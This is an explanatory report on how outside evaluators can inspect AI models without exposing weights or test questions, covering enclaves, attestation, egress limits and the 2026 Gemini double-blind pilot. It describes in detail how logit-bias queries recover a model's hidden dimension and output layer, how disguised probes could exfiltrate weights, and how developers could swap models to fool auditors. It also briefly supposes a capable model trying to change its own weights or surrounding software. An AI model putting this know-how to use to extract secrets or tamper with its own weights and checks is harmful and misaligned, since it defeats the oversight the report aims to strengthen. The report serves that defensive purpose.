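Three deployment arrangements distribute trust differently, so a developer who rejects one may accept another. In each, much depends on who hosts the machines. A developer that hosts them keeps its weights in-house, but the evaluator has to trust that the submitted analysis ran on the right model. If someone else hosts them, the developer has to send out a copy of its weights, which gives thieves a second target. Attestation can reassure both sides about the software, but it can't stop the host from switching off the service during an awkward investigation.

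Most of this does not exist yet. The paper describes the confidential computing as ready for production use, but calls the instrumentation layer "a concrete design that requires implementation and empirical validation". Its claim to resolve the conflict between access and secrecy is therefore a prediction. The paper suggests starting with a small pilot facility.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also reports wide academic agreement that secure infrastructure can support deeper access, but it notes a gap between what is possible and what anyone has put in place. The most concrete evidence so far comes from Pour Demain's trial, which ran vllm-lens inside enclaves on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The protection slowed the work by roughly a third. The trial did not test whether a dishonest evaluator could extract the weights.

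### How answers reveal the model

An interface that never outputs a model's weights can still reveal facts about them. The last step of a language model multiplies an internal vector (a list of numbers) by a fixed matrix *W* to get one score for each token in the model's vocabulary. The vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In Meta's early LLaMA models, the vector had between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, and the list of scores had 32,000.

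A model with a vocabulary of five tokens and an internal vector of length 2 shows why this matters. The numbers in brackets at the top are the internal vectors for three prompts, and each score is a row of *W* multiplied by one of them. For example, the score for token 4 on prompt A is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt A (1, 2) | Prompt B (3, 1) | Prompt C (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
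| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | −4 |

An outsider sees only the scores, but can notice that in every row the score for C is twice the score for A, minus the score for B. The scores for any further prompt would also be a mixture of the scores for A and B, with different multipliers, because any vector of length 2 is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and multiplying by *W* preserves the mixture. Five scores could vary in five independent ways, so an outsider who finds only two, however many prompts they try, can conclude that the internal vector has length 2.

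Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact against commercial models. Rounding errors prevent an exact match, so they looked for the point at which new prompts stopped adding sizeable variation. They tested the method on six open models whose dimensions they already knew, and the estimate was within one of the true length for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

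OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. Users could add a known bias to four unlikely tokens to raise them into the top five, then calculate how far each one's original score was below that of the likeliest token. By repeating this with other tokens, the researchers recovered the whole list of scores. With OpenAI's permission, they tried the method on five of its models.

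| Model | Length of internal vector | Cost of finding the length | Cost of recovering *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five lengths were right. The recovered matrices for ada and babbage were nearly identical to the real ones, apart from an ambiguity that can't be resolved from the outputs. For example, doubling every number in *W* and halving every internal vector would leave all the scores unchanged.

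*W* is only a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA, which has 65 billion weights, it would hold about 262 million (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach deeper layers and no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. Still, the length of the internal vector is a clue to a model's overall size, which OpenAI had chosen not to publish for GPT-4.

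After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make it harder or more expensive. The attack was about ten times cheaper when a user could both set biases and see probabilities, so one suggested defence was to forbid combining the two. This would not have stopped the attack completely, because the researchers could also recover scores without seeing probabilities, using about four queries per score.

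The models in the table are old, but the algebra still applies to any interface that returns complete scores. Evaluators with AL3 access, the highest of Charnock and colleagues' three levels, would get those scores directly.

Steering can reveal even more. Suppose the evaluator in the five-token example may add (1, 0) to the internal vector. Subtracting the old scores from the new ones leaves 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, which is the first column of *W*. Adding (0, 1) gives the second column, and the evaluator then has *W* exactly, without the ambiguity. Real models usually rescale the internal vector before this step, which complicates the arithmetic. Gradients are informative too. Earlier work cited by Carlini and colleagues used them to copy a two-layer network almost perfectly, though the method doesn't scale to large language models. Two tools that are fairly safe separately may be unsafe together,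 so a developer has to judge them in combination.

One defence that Carlini and colleagues propose would suit a public service but not an inspection. They padded GPT-2 Small with random extra dimensions so that it appeared to have an internal vector of length 1,024 instead of 768. This would mislead an evaluator as well as a thief. An inspection interface should withhold the length rather than give a false one. *Double Blind Evals* suggests deferred execution as a next step for the system it describes. The evaluator would describe a whole analysis in advance, and the system would fill in the model's details only when running it, so the evaluator would not need to learn the architecture.

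### A budget for outgoing data

Developers already use egress limits as one defence. Anthropic announced preliminary limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and expected to tighten them until even a thief who had broken into its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed. Those limits protect whole models from theft, and an inspection interface would need its own, tighter limit.

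Take a model with one trillion weights of 8 bits, or one byte, each. The weights occupy 1 terabyte (TB). Suppose the model has 100 layers, each producing 16,384 activations of two bytes for every token. The raw activations then come to

100 × 16,384 × 2 = 3,276,800 bytes

or about 3.3 megabytes (MB) per token. If the developer lets out one gigabyte (GB), the evaluator can take the activations for about 305 tokens, which is less than a page of text. A serious test might use 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, a million tokens in all.

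| What leaves, for a million tokens | Size | Compared with a 1 GB cap |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations from all 100 layers | 3.3 TB | About 3,300 times the cap |
| Raw activations from one layer | 33 GB | 33 times the cap |
| One 4-byte score per token | 4 MB | 0.4% of the cap |
| One yes-or-no verdict per token | 125 kilobytes | About 0.01% of the cap |

The full set of activations is over three times as large as the model, so any cap that protects the weights would also block it. The analysis therefore has to run inside, and only summaries can leave.

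The cap should also apply to all evaluators combined. One gigabyte is a thousandth of this model, so a thief who used up the allowance every day would need 1,000 days to take the weights. If ten evaluators each had their own allowance and the thief controlled all ten accounts, the theft would take 100 days.

But the volume of data is a poor measure of what it reveals. Two bytes are enough to reveal the length of the internal vector, 16,384, while a gigabyte of the evaluator's own prompts would tell them nothing new. A dishonest evaluator could also submit a program presented as a probe that sends out the model's weights in place of scores. Each 4-byte score has room for four weights, so one run over a million tokens would release four million weights while using 0.4% of the cap. That is a tiny share of the model's trillion weights, but the evaluator could choose which ones to take.

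The pipeline therefore has to limit the kind of answer it releases as well as the amount of data. If it rounds each score to a yes or no, the same trick yields a thirty-second as much data. If it releases only the percentage of 1,000 prompts that the probe flagged, there are 1,001 possible answers, so each carries about 10 bits.

An evaluator who sees only percentages could still work out the probe's result for a single prompt by running it on 1,000 prompts, dropping one, running it again and comparing the two percentages. The pipeline could hide the difference by adding a small random error to each percentage. One prompt changes the percentage by about 0.1 points, so an error of around one point would conceal it and would hardly matter to an evaluator checking whether the share is nearer 5% or 40%. But an evaluator who repeated the query 400 times and averaged the answers would reduce the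 error to about 0.05 points. The developer would therefore also have to limit repeated queries and have someone read the submitted code.

### Unexpected leads

Auditors may object that a fixed menu of tools lets them investigate only questions that someone foresaw. If a probe for deception responds strongly to prompts that mention a particular date, an auditor might want to switch off one component of the model, see what changes, and use the result to choose the next component. If the menu has no command for this, the investigation stops there. A developer that writes the menu could also leave out the tools most likely to embarrass it, perhaps without meaning to.

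The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was similarly restricted, although it took place on site. According to Goyal and colleagues, it covered only seven questions agreed in advance, and the researchers could not query the main model involved. An interface to that model would have helped them, but a menu of tools written before the attack might not have included the ones they needed.

The simplest remedy is to accept new programs as well as standard commands, and to approve each one before it runs. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic rehearsed this. The institute supplied code that tested a model on biology questions, and each side could approve or refuse every computation. The test itself took under two hours. The questions and the model, the old GPT-2, were already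 public, so the rehearsal showed that the procedure works but not that Anthropic would approve the same requests for a model it wanted to protect.

Approval also takes time. According to *Double Blind Evals*, legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power, are the main bottleneck in evaluations that protect both sides' secrets. If each review took two days, reviewing ten leads in succession would take 20 working days, but Charnock and colleagues note that some outside evaluators get less than a week with a model before its release.

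*INTCC* offers a faster method. It lets users send new actions after the protected program has started, and produces cryptographic evidence of what happened that someone can check afterwards. Checking afterwards is reasonable for an action that returns a yes or no, but less suitable for one that returns a large file, because the developer can't recall the file if the check fails.

An AI agent could also do the exploring. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes private audits of this sort inside protected hardware. The agent could look at whatever seemed relevant and change direction as it learned more, while the human auditor would receive only its conclusions. But the agent could make mistakes that the auditor can't see. In one of the paper's checks, a second AI tool concluded that the first assessment had wrongly reported some files as missing from a software project. The researchers who investigated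 the Hugging Face attack also found their agents' work unreliable but, unlike the auditor, they could look at the transcripts.

None of these remedies fully replaces a person who can open another file on a hunch. A developer could still offer a restricted interface for most evaluations if it agreed to make an exception when an evaluator documents a worrying result and can't explain it using the menu. The developer would then have to run a custom analysis within a few days or let the evaluator continue on site. If it refused both, the evaluator should be free to publish the refusal.

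## Inspection inside sealed hardware

Whoever runs a restricted interface can read what passes through it. A developer running it sees the evaluator's test questions, while anyone else running it can copy the weights. An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), prevents both because even the machine's operator can't read the enclave's memory. Two parties who distrust each other can then run a test on a machine that only one of them controls.

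An early proposal, *TRUCE* (2024), compared testing a model in an enclave with asking a third party to host the test. Everyone would have to trust the third party to keep the model secret and to ensure that the test questions had not leaked into its training. An enclave brings the model and the questions together only in memory that outsiders can't read.

### How an enclave keeps a secret

Trask and colleagues explain the mechanism in *Double Blind Evals*. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

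When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. An operator who copies the memory or removes the disk gets only encrypted data.

Encryption alone does not protect the secrets, because the programs inside the enclave process them in readable form and could send them to anyone. Both parties therefore need to know which programs are running. As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control. Changing one line of code in any layer changes that layer's fingerprint. The chip signs the full set of fingerprints, called measurements, to produce the attestation report.

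An enclave's operating system also has remote login, keyboard and screen switched off. Otherwise an administrator could log in remotely, as on an ordinary server, and alter a program after the chip has signed its report.

### One test, from start to shutdown

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 secret questions and a developer has a secret model. They agree on the software and on who will receive the results, and one of them rents a cloud machine with an enclave. Each then sends the enclave a fresh random number and asks for an attestation report that includes it.

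*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists the checks each party should make on the signed report. The chip maker's certificates must confirm the signature, the measurements must match the software the party expects, and the random number must be the one the party just sent. Without the random number, an operator could show a genuine report from last week while running different software today.

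The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started. Each party uses this key to open an encrypted connection that only that enclave can read. Without the key in the report, an operator could forward a genuine report from one enclave while receiving the secrets on an ordinary machine.

The developer sends the weights, and the evaluator the questions, only after these checks. In PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for such collaborations, the test runs once both parties have approved the code. The enclave sends the results to the agreed recipient and shuts down. The party that rented the machine can switch it off early, but has no other special power.

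The enclave can also produce evidence for people who did not take part. For AI tools that help public agencies assess grant applications, Bicakci suggests that the enclave sign a dated record linking the fingerprints of the application, the model and the scoring rules to the output. A similar record of a safety test would let a regulator confirm later that a published score came from a particular run, but not that the score was fair or that the test was any good.

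Attestation also doesn't show that the developer sent the same weights that the public service uses. The enclave could compute a fingerprint of the weights it receives, but the evaluator would also need to know that the public service's weights have the same fingerprint. British inspectors had the same problem when they tried to match the source code Huawei gave them to the software running on its deployed equipment.

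### Approving code that you cannot read

A measurement is useful only if the parties know which software produces it. They can check this when the software has reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical file. Ordinary builds often differ because the tools insert details such as the time. With a reproducible build, the evaluator can compile the code, compute the file's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the report. Anyone else can do the same, and one person publishing a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

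The lowest layers of software are closed, so nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues accept this because the evaluator already has to trust the chip maker's signature. Those layers are also the same for every customer, so an operator can't prepare a special version to spy on one evaluator.

Open code is enough when the task is simple. In a standard puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Both can read a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and send in their bank balances. An AI test is harder because each side would have to approve code that the other won't show. The code that runs the model may reveal the model's design, and the code that grades the model may reveal what the evaluator is looking for.

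Even secret programs are made of simple operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices, which are public and reveal little by themselves. Trask and colleagues' solution therefore lets the developer show most of its code and black out the sensitive parts. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden parts use only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can hide sensitive parts of its grading code in the same way.

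This list stops hidden code from opening a network connection, but not from hiding information in the agreed result. The developer would still want an egress limit to restrict how many weights a grading program could disguise as scores. Hidden code in the model could encode the test questions in its answers, so the answers should go only to the evaluator. A dishonest developer might also use permitted functions to recognise dangerous questions and insert a refusal that the public version wouldn't give. That would make the result wrong even though the questions stayed secret.

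### The Gemini pilot

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first test of this kind to protect real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it "double-blind" because the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluator's questions.

The main purpose was to stop test questions from leaking into training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study of 31 models as strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of them.

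The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google described it in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest of its Gemini 2.5 models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It was more than a year old and had never been Google's strongest model, so the company's description of it as "frontier class" is generous. It was still a commercial model whose weights Google keeps secret.

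It ran in Google's cloud on a single NVIDIA H100, a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computing) with 80 gigabytes of memory. An Intel processor encrypted the rest of the machine's memory. PySyft managed the approvals.

AVERI, the auditing institute, supplied questions from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, whose subjects included chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and its staff graded them. MINT Research says that Google then received a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures; nobody published a safety score.

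Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately evaluated the same model. It used its own secret prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The forerunner was the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2 by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes it as small-scale, and it used only five rows from a biology dataset. MINT Research says transferring the material and running the test took 71 seconds. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* gives a figure of under two hours, which presumably includes more of the procedure. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the trial helped find missing features but did not achieve the central aim of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

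The 2026 pilot met that aim but did not examine the model's internals. The evaluators sent questions and read answers, as they could have done through an ordinary API. The enclave protected their questions better than an API would have, but gave them no more insight into why the model answered as it did.

### Google's place in the chain of trust

Trask and colleagues admit several weaknesses in the pilot. Google's engineers could not practically run Gemini using only parts from open-source libraries, so some proprietary code remained that AVERI could not read or restrict to permitted functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated how Google builds it. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation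 report.

These weaknesses are worse in combination. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company, as long as that company and the chip maker do not conspire. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and was therefore the party AVERI wanted to keep from seeing the questions. Google also wrote the unread code, built the operating system, ran the machine and vouched for the report.

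AVERI had good reason to think that Google would find it difficult to see the test prompts, but it had to take part of that on trust, so Isaac and colleagues go too far in writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". There is no sign that Google tried. The claim also lacks an independent check, because all 30 people who signed the technical report belonged to participating organisations, and half worked for Google. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of AI models from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

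The pilot protects better against accidents. Questions sent through an API can end up in a log, and an engineer unaware of the test may later add that log to a training set. In the enclave, Google's ordinary systems should never hold the questions in readable form. Accidental leaks are probably more common than deliberate spying, so this is a real improvement even with Google involved.

Google took less of a risk than AVERI, because its weights never left its own cloud. Running the test in another company's cloud would have given AVERI stronger protection, but Google would then have had to trust that company's machines with its weights. Another remedy is to reduce the need to trust any one company. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype for running AI models on commercial hardware with roots of trust that users can verify separately. The prototype also keeps tamper-proof records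 of the software. In a test with a small Llama model, these checks took up a single-digit percentage of the GPU's processing time, in addition to the enclave's own overhead.

### Reading activations in an enclave

Pour Demain's trial of vllm-lens on GLM-5.1 copied out the model's activations, which is closer to what an overseer of a suspicious model would need. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave, running on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, made the model about 7% slower in ordinary use but 33% slower with the tools attached.

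The difference comes from how a GPU receives its instructions. Producing one token takes hundreds of operations, and the computer's main processor normally has to send an instruction for each. To save time, the software records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. But the hooks in vllm-lens are ordinary program code, which a replay skips. To use them, the software has to turn off the recording and send every instruction separately.

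An enclave hardly slows the work inside the GPU, but it does slow the traffic between the GPU and the main processor, because that traffic has to be encrypted. Each instruction sent adds this delay, so sending hundreds of them adds it hundreds of times. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings from a setup other than GLM-5.1, and these timings separate the effect of the hooks from the effect of turning off the recording.

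| How the model runs | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded instructions, no hooks | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Separate instructions, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Separate instructions, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

The hooks themselves add little delay. The table also shows that the headline figure of 33% leaves out most of the slowdown. Even without an enclave, the run with hooks takes 3.5 times as long as ordinary use (1.567 ÷ 0.445), and with the enclave it takes 4.9 times as long.

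That slowdown is tolerable for a test with a few thousand prompts, but it would be a serious problem for a search through millions. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could keep only the layers under study in the slow mode. Their company sells enclaves, so an independent measurement would be useful. The weights of GLM-5.1 are also public, so the trial did not require persuading a developer to risk a secret.

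By most accounts, running a model in an enclave slows ordinary use only slightly. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same tasks with and without protection on one machine with NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs, and found that a correctly configured enclave reduced output by a low single-digit percentage. NVIDIA says attestation is typically needed only once, at the start, and adds no delay to individual requests. It also says that encryption slows small pieces of work more, which fits the results with vllm-lens. The figure of less than 5% in the Gemini pilot report also comes from NVIDIA, not from measurements during the pilot.

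### Changing the analysis partway through

Attestation describes the software that an enclave started with. An inspector following an unexpected lead wants to run code written after that point, which enclaves are built to prevent. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* notes that enclaves disable debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, which would let someone monitor or alter a program as it runs. Those features would help a spy, but they also closely resemble the tools an inspector uses to find out why a model did something.

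*INTCC*, by Bing, Zhang and Zhang, divides the protected environment in two to try to let an inspector work with secrets without seeing them. The inspector types commands in one part, which has no direct access to anything secret. The other part holds the secrets and carries out the commands. Attestation covers the second part's software, which does not change during the session. When a command produces something secret, the inspector gets only a random label for it, which they can use in the next command.

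Each piece of data in *INTCC* has one of five sensitivity levels, from raw secrets to material that anyone may see. The result of a calculation takes the highest level among its inputs, and only functions that the parties approved in advance can lower it. For example, the activations for one prompt might have to stay inside the hardware. The inspector could see an average only after one approved function had averaged activations over 1,000 prompts and another had added random noise.

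The system records every command and puts a fingerprint of the record into the signed attestation report. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof that every command followed the rules. The developer can check that nothing forbidden came out, but can't read the commands and so doesn't learn what the inspector suspects. An ordinary permission request could reveal this.

When Bing and colleagues retrained language models on 1,000 examples, the overhead was about 4.5%. It was under 1% for models with around seven or eight billion weights retrained on 10,000 examples. Data analysis was up to 17% slower. These overheads are on top of those of an ordinary enclave, and the tests used only one GPU.

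The design would need new rules before it could protect a frontier model, because averaging and noise are meant to hide single records, not a model's weights. An average of activations may still help someone work out a layer's weights. Somebody would have to decide which summaries are safe and write approved functions to produce them.

Another option is to put an AI auditor in the enclave, as *Agentic Witnessing* and *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* both propose. The second paper would use an open language model, which could repeatedly check a company's internal practices. Both sides could examine the auditor beforehand, and attestation would show that nobody had replaced it. But a developer could practise on its own copy of the model until it found records the auditor would approve.

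Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help contain very capable models. They write that if a model tried to change its own weights or the software around it, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. *INTCC*'s account of attestation gives a reason to doubt this, because a report made at the start doesn't cover later changes. Detecting those changes would require continued measurements that the model couldn't interfere with.

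### What both sides must still trust

An enclave reduces the number of people the parties must trust, but they must still trust the chip maker. If the secrets in a chip leaked, or the maker mishandled the keys behind its certificates, someone could sign false reports that passed every check. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so a regulator in China, or even in Europe, might worry that the US government could pressure them.

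Attestation also can't rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors in the approved software, as *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out. Open-source firmware and outside audits help, but chip makers and cloud companies have to pay for them with no clear return.

WhatsApp's experience shows why such audits are worth having. Meta built a service that processes users' WhatsApp messages in enclaves so that Meta cannot read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, including eight severe ones that might have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. One lesson was never to trust data that the measurement doesn't cover. If a company as large as Meta makes such mistakes, a small evaluation team probably will too.

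Physical custody of the hardware is a harder problem. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke the guarantees of current enclaves, and Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop such attacks. That answer may be acceptable to a business renting machines from a cloud company that secures its buildings and has no interest in the business's data. It is less reassuring in an AI inspection, where one side may own the building and want the other side's secrets.

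The danger of a physical attack depends on who has the machine. If the developer keeps it, the attack threatens the secrecy of the evaluator's questions, because the developer already has the weights. If a government laboratory keeps it, the weights are at risk, and they would be valuable enough to justify an expensive attack. The two sides could put the machine in a locked cage with cameras and seals that both can check, but then they would be relying partly on guards again.

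France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications. ANSSI also says that it makes attacks harder and is a valuable layer of defence, but is not enough on its own to secure a whole system. The paper recommends that providers let customers attest all the software they depend on. The Gemini pilot did not fully meet that standard, because outsiders could not reproduce every build.

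Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog, supports enclaves and praises the messaging service Signal's use of them, but says that their list of known vulnerabilities grows every year and that the systems for checking attestation don't work at scale. An evaluator could therefore reasonably use an enclave for questions that would be hard to replace, while keeping the most dangerous ones off any machine that the developer controls.

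### Models spread over many machines

The Gemini pilot fitted on one GPU, but the strongest models need more than one. A model with one trillion weights of one byte each needs 1,000 gigabytes for the weights alone, which would need 13 GPUs like the one in the pilot. A server with eight H200s has about 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, so it could hold the model but would have little room left for its calculations. Larger models need several servers, and the connections between those servers have to be encrypted too.

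When a model runs on several servers, each server needs its own attestation. If each holds a few of the model's layers, an attacker who compromises one gets only that server's share of the weights. But every test question passes through all the layers, so the activations on that server could reveal something about every question.

The risk grows with the number of servers. Suppose each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a flaw that exposes its data. With three servers, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3%. With 100 servers, it is about 9.5%.

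Testing a model takes far fewer machines than serving it to the public. A company may run thousands of copies of a model for its customers, but an evaluator can put a few thousand questions to one copy. The developer would have to move only that copy to a small group of protected servers. Tests of agents are harder because agents need websites, programs and other computers to work on. The evaluator would have to simulate these inside the protected servers or open a connection that could leak secrets.

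Good evidence about larger systems is only beginning to appear. Before publishing its own measurements in June, Tinfoil (2026) found that nearly all public ones covered a single GPU of NVIDIA's previous generation, and that the only paper on several GPUs had used emulated drivers. In July, *Prem launches Enclave for secure sovereign AI clusters* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Prem AI was selling a system meant to protect a whole cluster, but this was the vendor's own claim.

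*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* claims that confidential computing is ready for production. That seems right for a model on one server but is less certain for a model spread over many. Trask and colleagues plan to test it on clusters of H100 and B200 GPUs next. A convincing trial would run a current frontier model in a cloud that its developer doesn't own and let the evaluator read activations as well as answers.

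## Proving a fact about a model without showing the model

The public learns little from a safety test unless the model that passed it is the one they use. Bluemke and colleagues point out that people who rely on an audited model may ask whether its answers come from the version the auditors examined. Of the five properties of a controlled information flow, those concerned with verification depend on the two versions being the same.

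A developer might swap models to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to do this that customers would struggle to notice, such as using a smaller model when traffic is heavy, rounding the weights more coarsely, or cutting the model's reasoning time. A developer might also want to deceive an auditor. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions "fairwashing", in which a provider serves customers a biased model but switches to an unbiased one during an audit.

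### Huawei's source code and Britain's networks

British inspectors spent a decade on a similar problem at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury. They read source code, but telephone companies ran binaries, the files Huawei built from that code in China. To show that the two matched, the inspectors had to build each product themselves and get an equivalent binary.

They first tried in 2011, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020). The attempt failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to supply all the code and make every product matchable. By 2018 the centre had matched one product, but British operators couldn't install that version because it depended on other software their networks didn't have.

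HCSEC completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, but its Oversight Board (2019) could not confirm that they covered the software in use. The board blamed Huawei's build process. The build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some tools could turn the same source into different binaries, and components with the same version number differed significantly.

A year later the centre had matched eight builds. Each match was still a special project for Britain rather than a normal result of Huawei's build process, so officials doubted that the matching would last. The four British operators were also running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and a match for one version did not cover the others. Huawei promised matching binaries for all officially released versions of its carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC)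 Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* recorded the expected progress on matching but no overall improvement in product quality.

The board had warned in 2019 that a match between source and binary gives no assurance about engineering quality or security. Similarly, evidence that the public is using the inspected AI model makes the inspection relevant but doesn't make the model safer.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the weights

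AI inspectors can avoid much of Huawei's difficulty because they can examine the weights that the service uses, without rebuilding them. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, like the ones that protect a log. The fingerprint is far too short to be useful to a thief, but it serves as a commitment to those weights because nobody knows a practical way to find a second set with the same fingerprint.

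Inspectors can then compute the fingerprint of the model they are inspecting and compare it with the published one. If the developer updates the model, it has to publish a new fingerprint, and everyone can see that the old test results may no longer apply. The fingerprint doesn't show whether the update was a trivial correction or a major change.

The developer should commit to everything that affects the answers. In Song's design, the commitment covers the weights exactly as the service stores them, including any rounding, along with hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. If it covered only the weights, a developer could tell the model to be cautious during the test and remove that instruction afterwards.

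A developer could still publish the fingerprint of one model and run another, so overseers need a way to check that the fingerprinted model produced the answers users receive. Hardware attestation does this with less computation than the alternatives, provided everyone trusts the chip maker and whoever holds the machine. Otherwise, someone must rerun some of the model's computation, or the developer must prove that it ran the computation correctly.

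### A spot check on 300 requests

Suppose a developer logs every request and answer, and sends a regulator the log's latest fingerprint each night. The regulator picks 300 requests at random, and inspectors at the developer's offices run them again on the committed weights. If a different model answered 1% of all requests, the chance that the sample misses every one of them is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of catching the substitution. That chance is practically the same for a million requests or a billion, because it depends on the share of requests substituted, not their number. But if a different model answered only one request in 1,000, the sample would miss every substitution 74% of the time. A developer that swapped the model for a single customer would probably go undetected unless the regulator sampled that customer's requests separately.

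The check works only if the developer logs every request, because no sample will find substituted requests that were left out. Overseers could test for omissions by sending requests from ordinary accounts and later asking to see the matching entries. They also have to choose the sample after the developer has fixed the log. Song's design can instead derive the sample from the developer's own commitment, so that no regulator need be involved, but a developer could then keep making new commitments until it got a convenient sample. To allow for up to 2⁶⁴ such attempts, the design needs 315 samples from a single response, and even these rule out only cheating on half or more of the work.

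The check also assumes that the same model gives the same answer twice. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the results of ordinary AI computation vary with the software, the number of requests running together and the order of additions. Rounding causes this variation. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because 100.4 rounds down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A tiny difference can change one token, which changes all the text after it, so an honest developer could fail an exact comparison.

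The check can also miss a substitution, because two models often give the same answer to a simple question. If that happened for half of the substituted requests, the chance of missing them all would rise from 4.9% to 22%.

Comparing activations instead of answers reduces both errors. *TOPLOC*, a 2025 method, stores a fingerprint of the activations that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and tolerates small rounding differences. In its tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm, even across different kinds of GPU. However, the checker must have the weights, so a developer that wants to keep them secret has to let inspectors work on its premises or in an enclave.

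Anchuri and colleagues check a sample of the computation behind a single answer. The provider first commits to every activation in that computation. The checker picks one number in the output, recalculates it from the activations and weights that feed into it, then picks one of those activations and repeats the process back to the prompt. Checking isolated activations was less reliable because the differences between two models tended to show only in later layers. The provider's extra work takes milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. But the method is meant to catch a substantially different model, not a subtle alteration, and every check exposes some of the model's weights and activations.

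### How a zero-knowledge proof hides the weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can prove a fact about a model to people who never see its weights. For example, suppose a model has two secret weights, 3 and 5. It multiplies each weight by the matching input, adds the results and, as in the split-key example, keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11. For the inputs 2 and 4, the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26, so the output is 4. The developer wants to prove that this output is correct.

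1. The developer commits to the weights.
2. It picks two random numbers, 7 and 1, as masks and commits to them too. It announces what the model would output if the masks were its weights: 2 × 7 + 4 × 1 = 18, which leaves 7.
3. The checker picks a random number, here 6.
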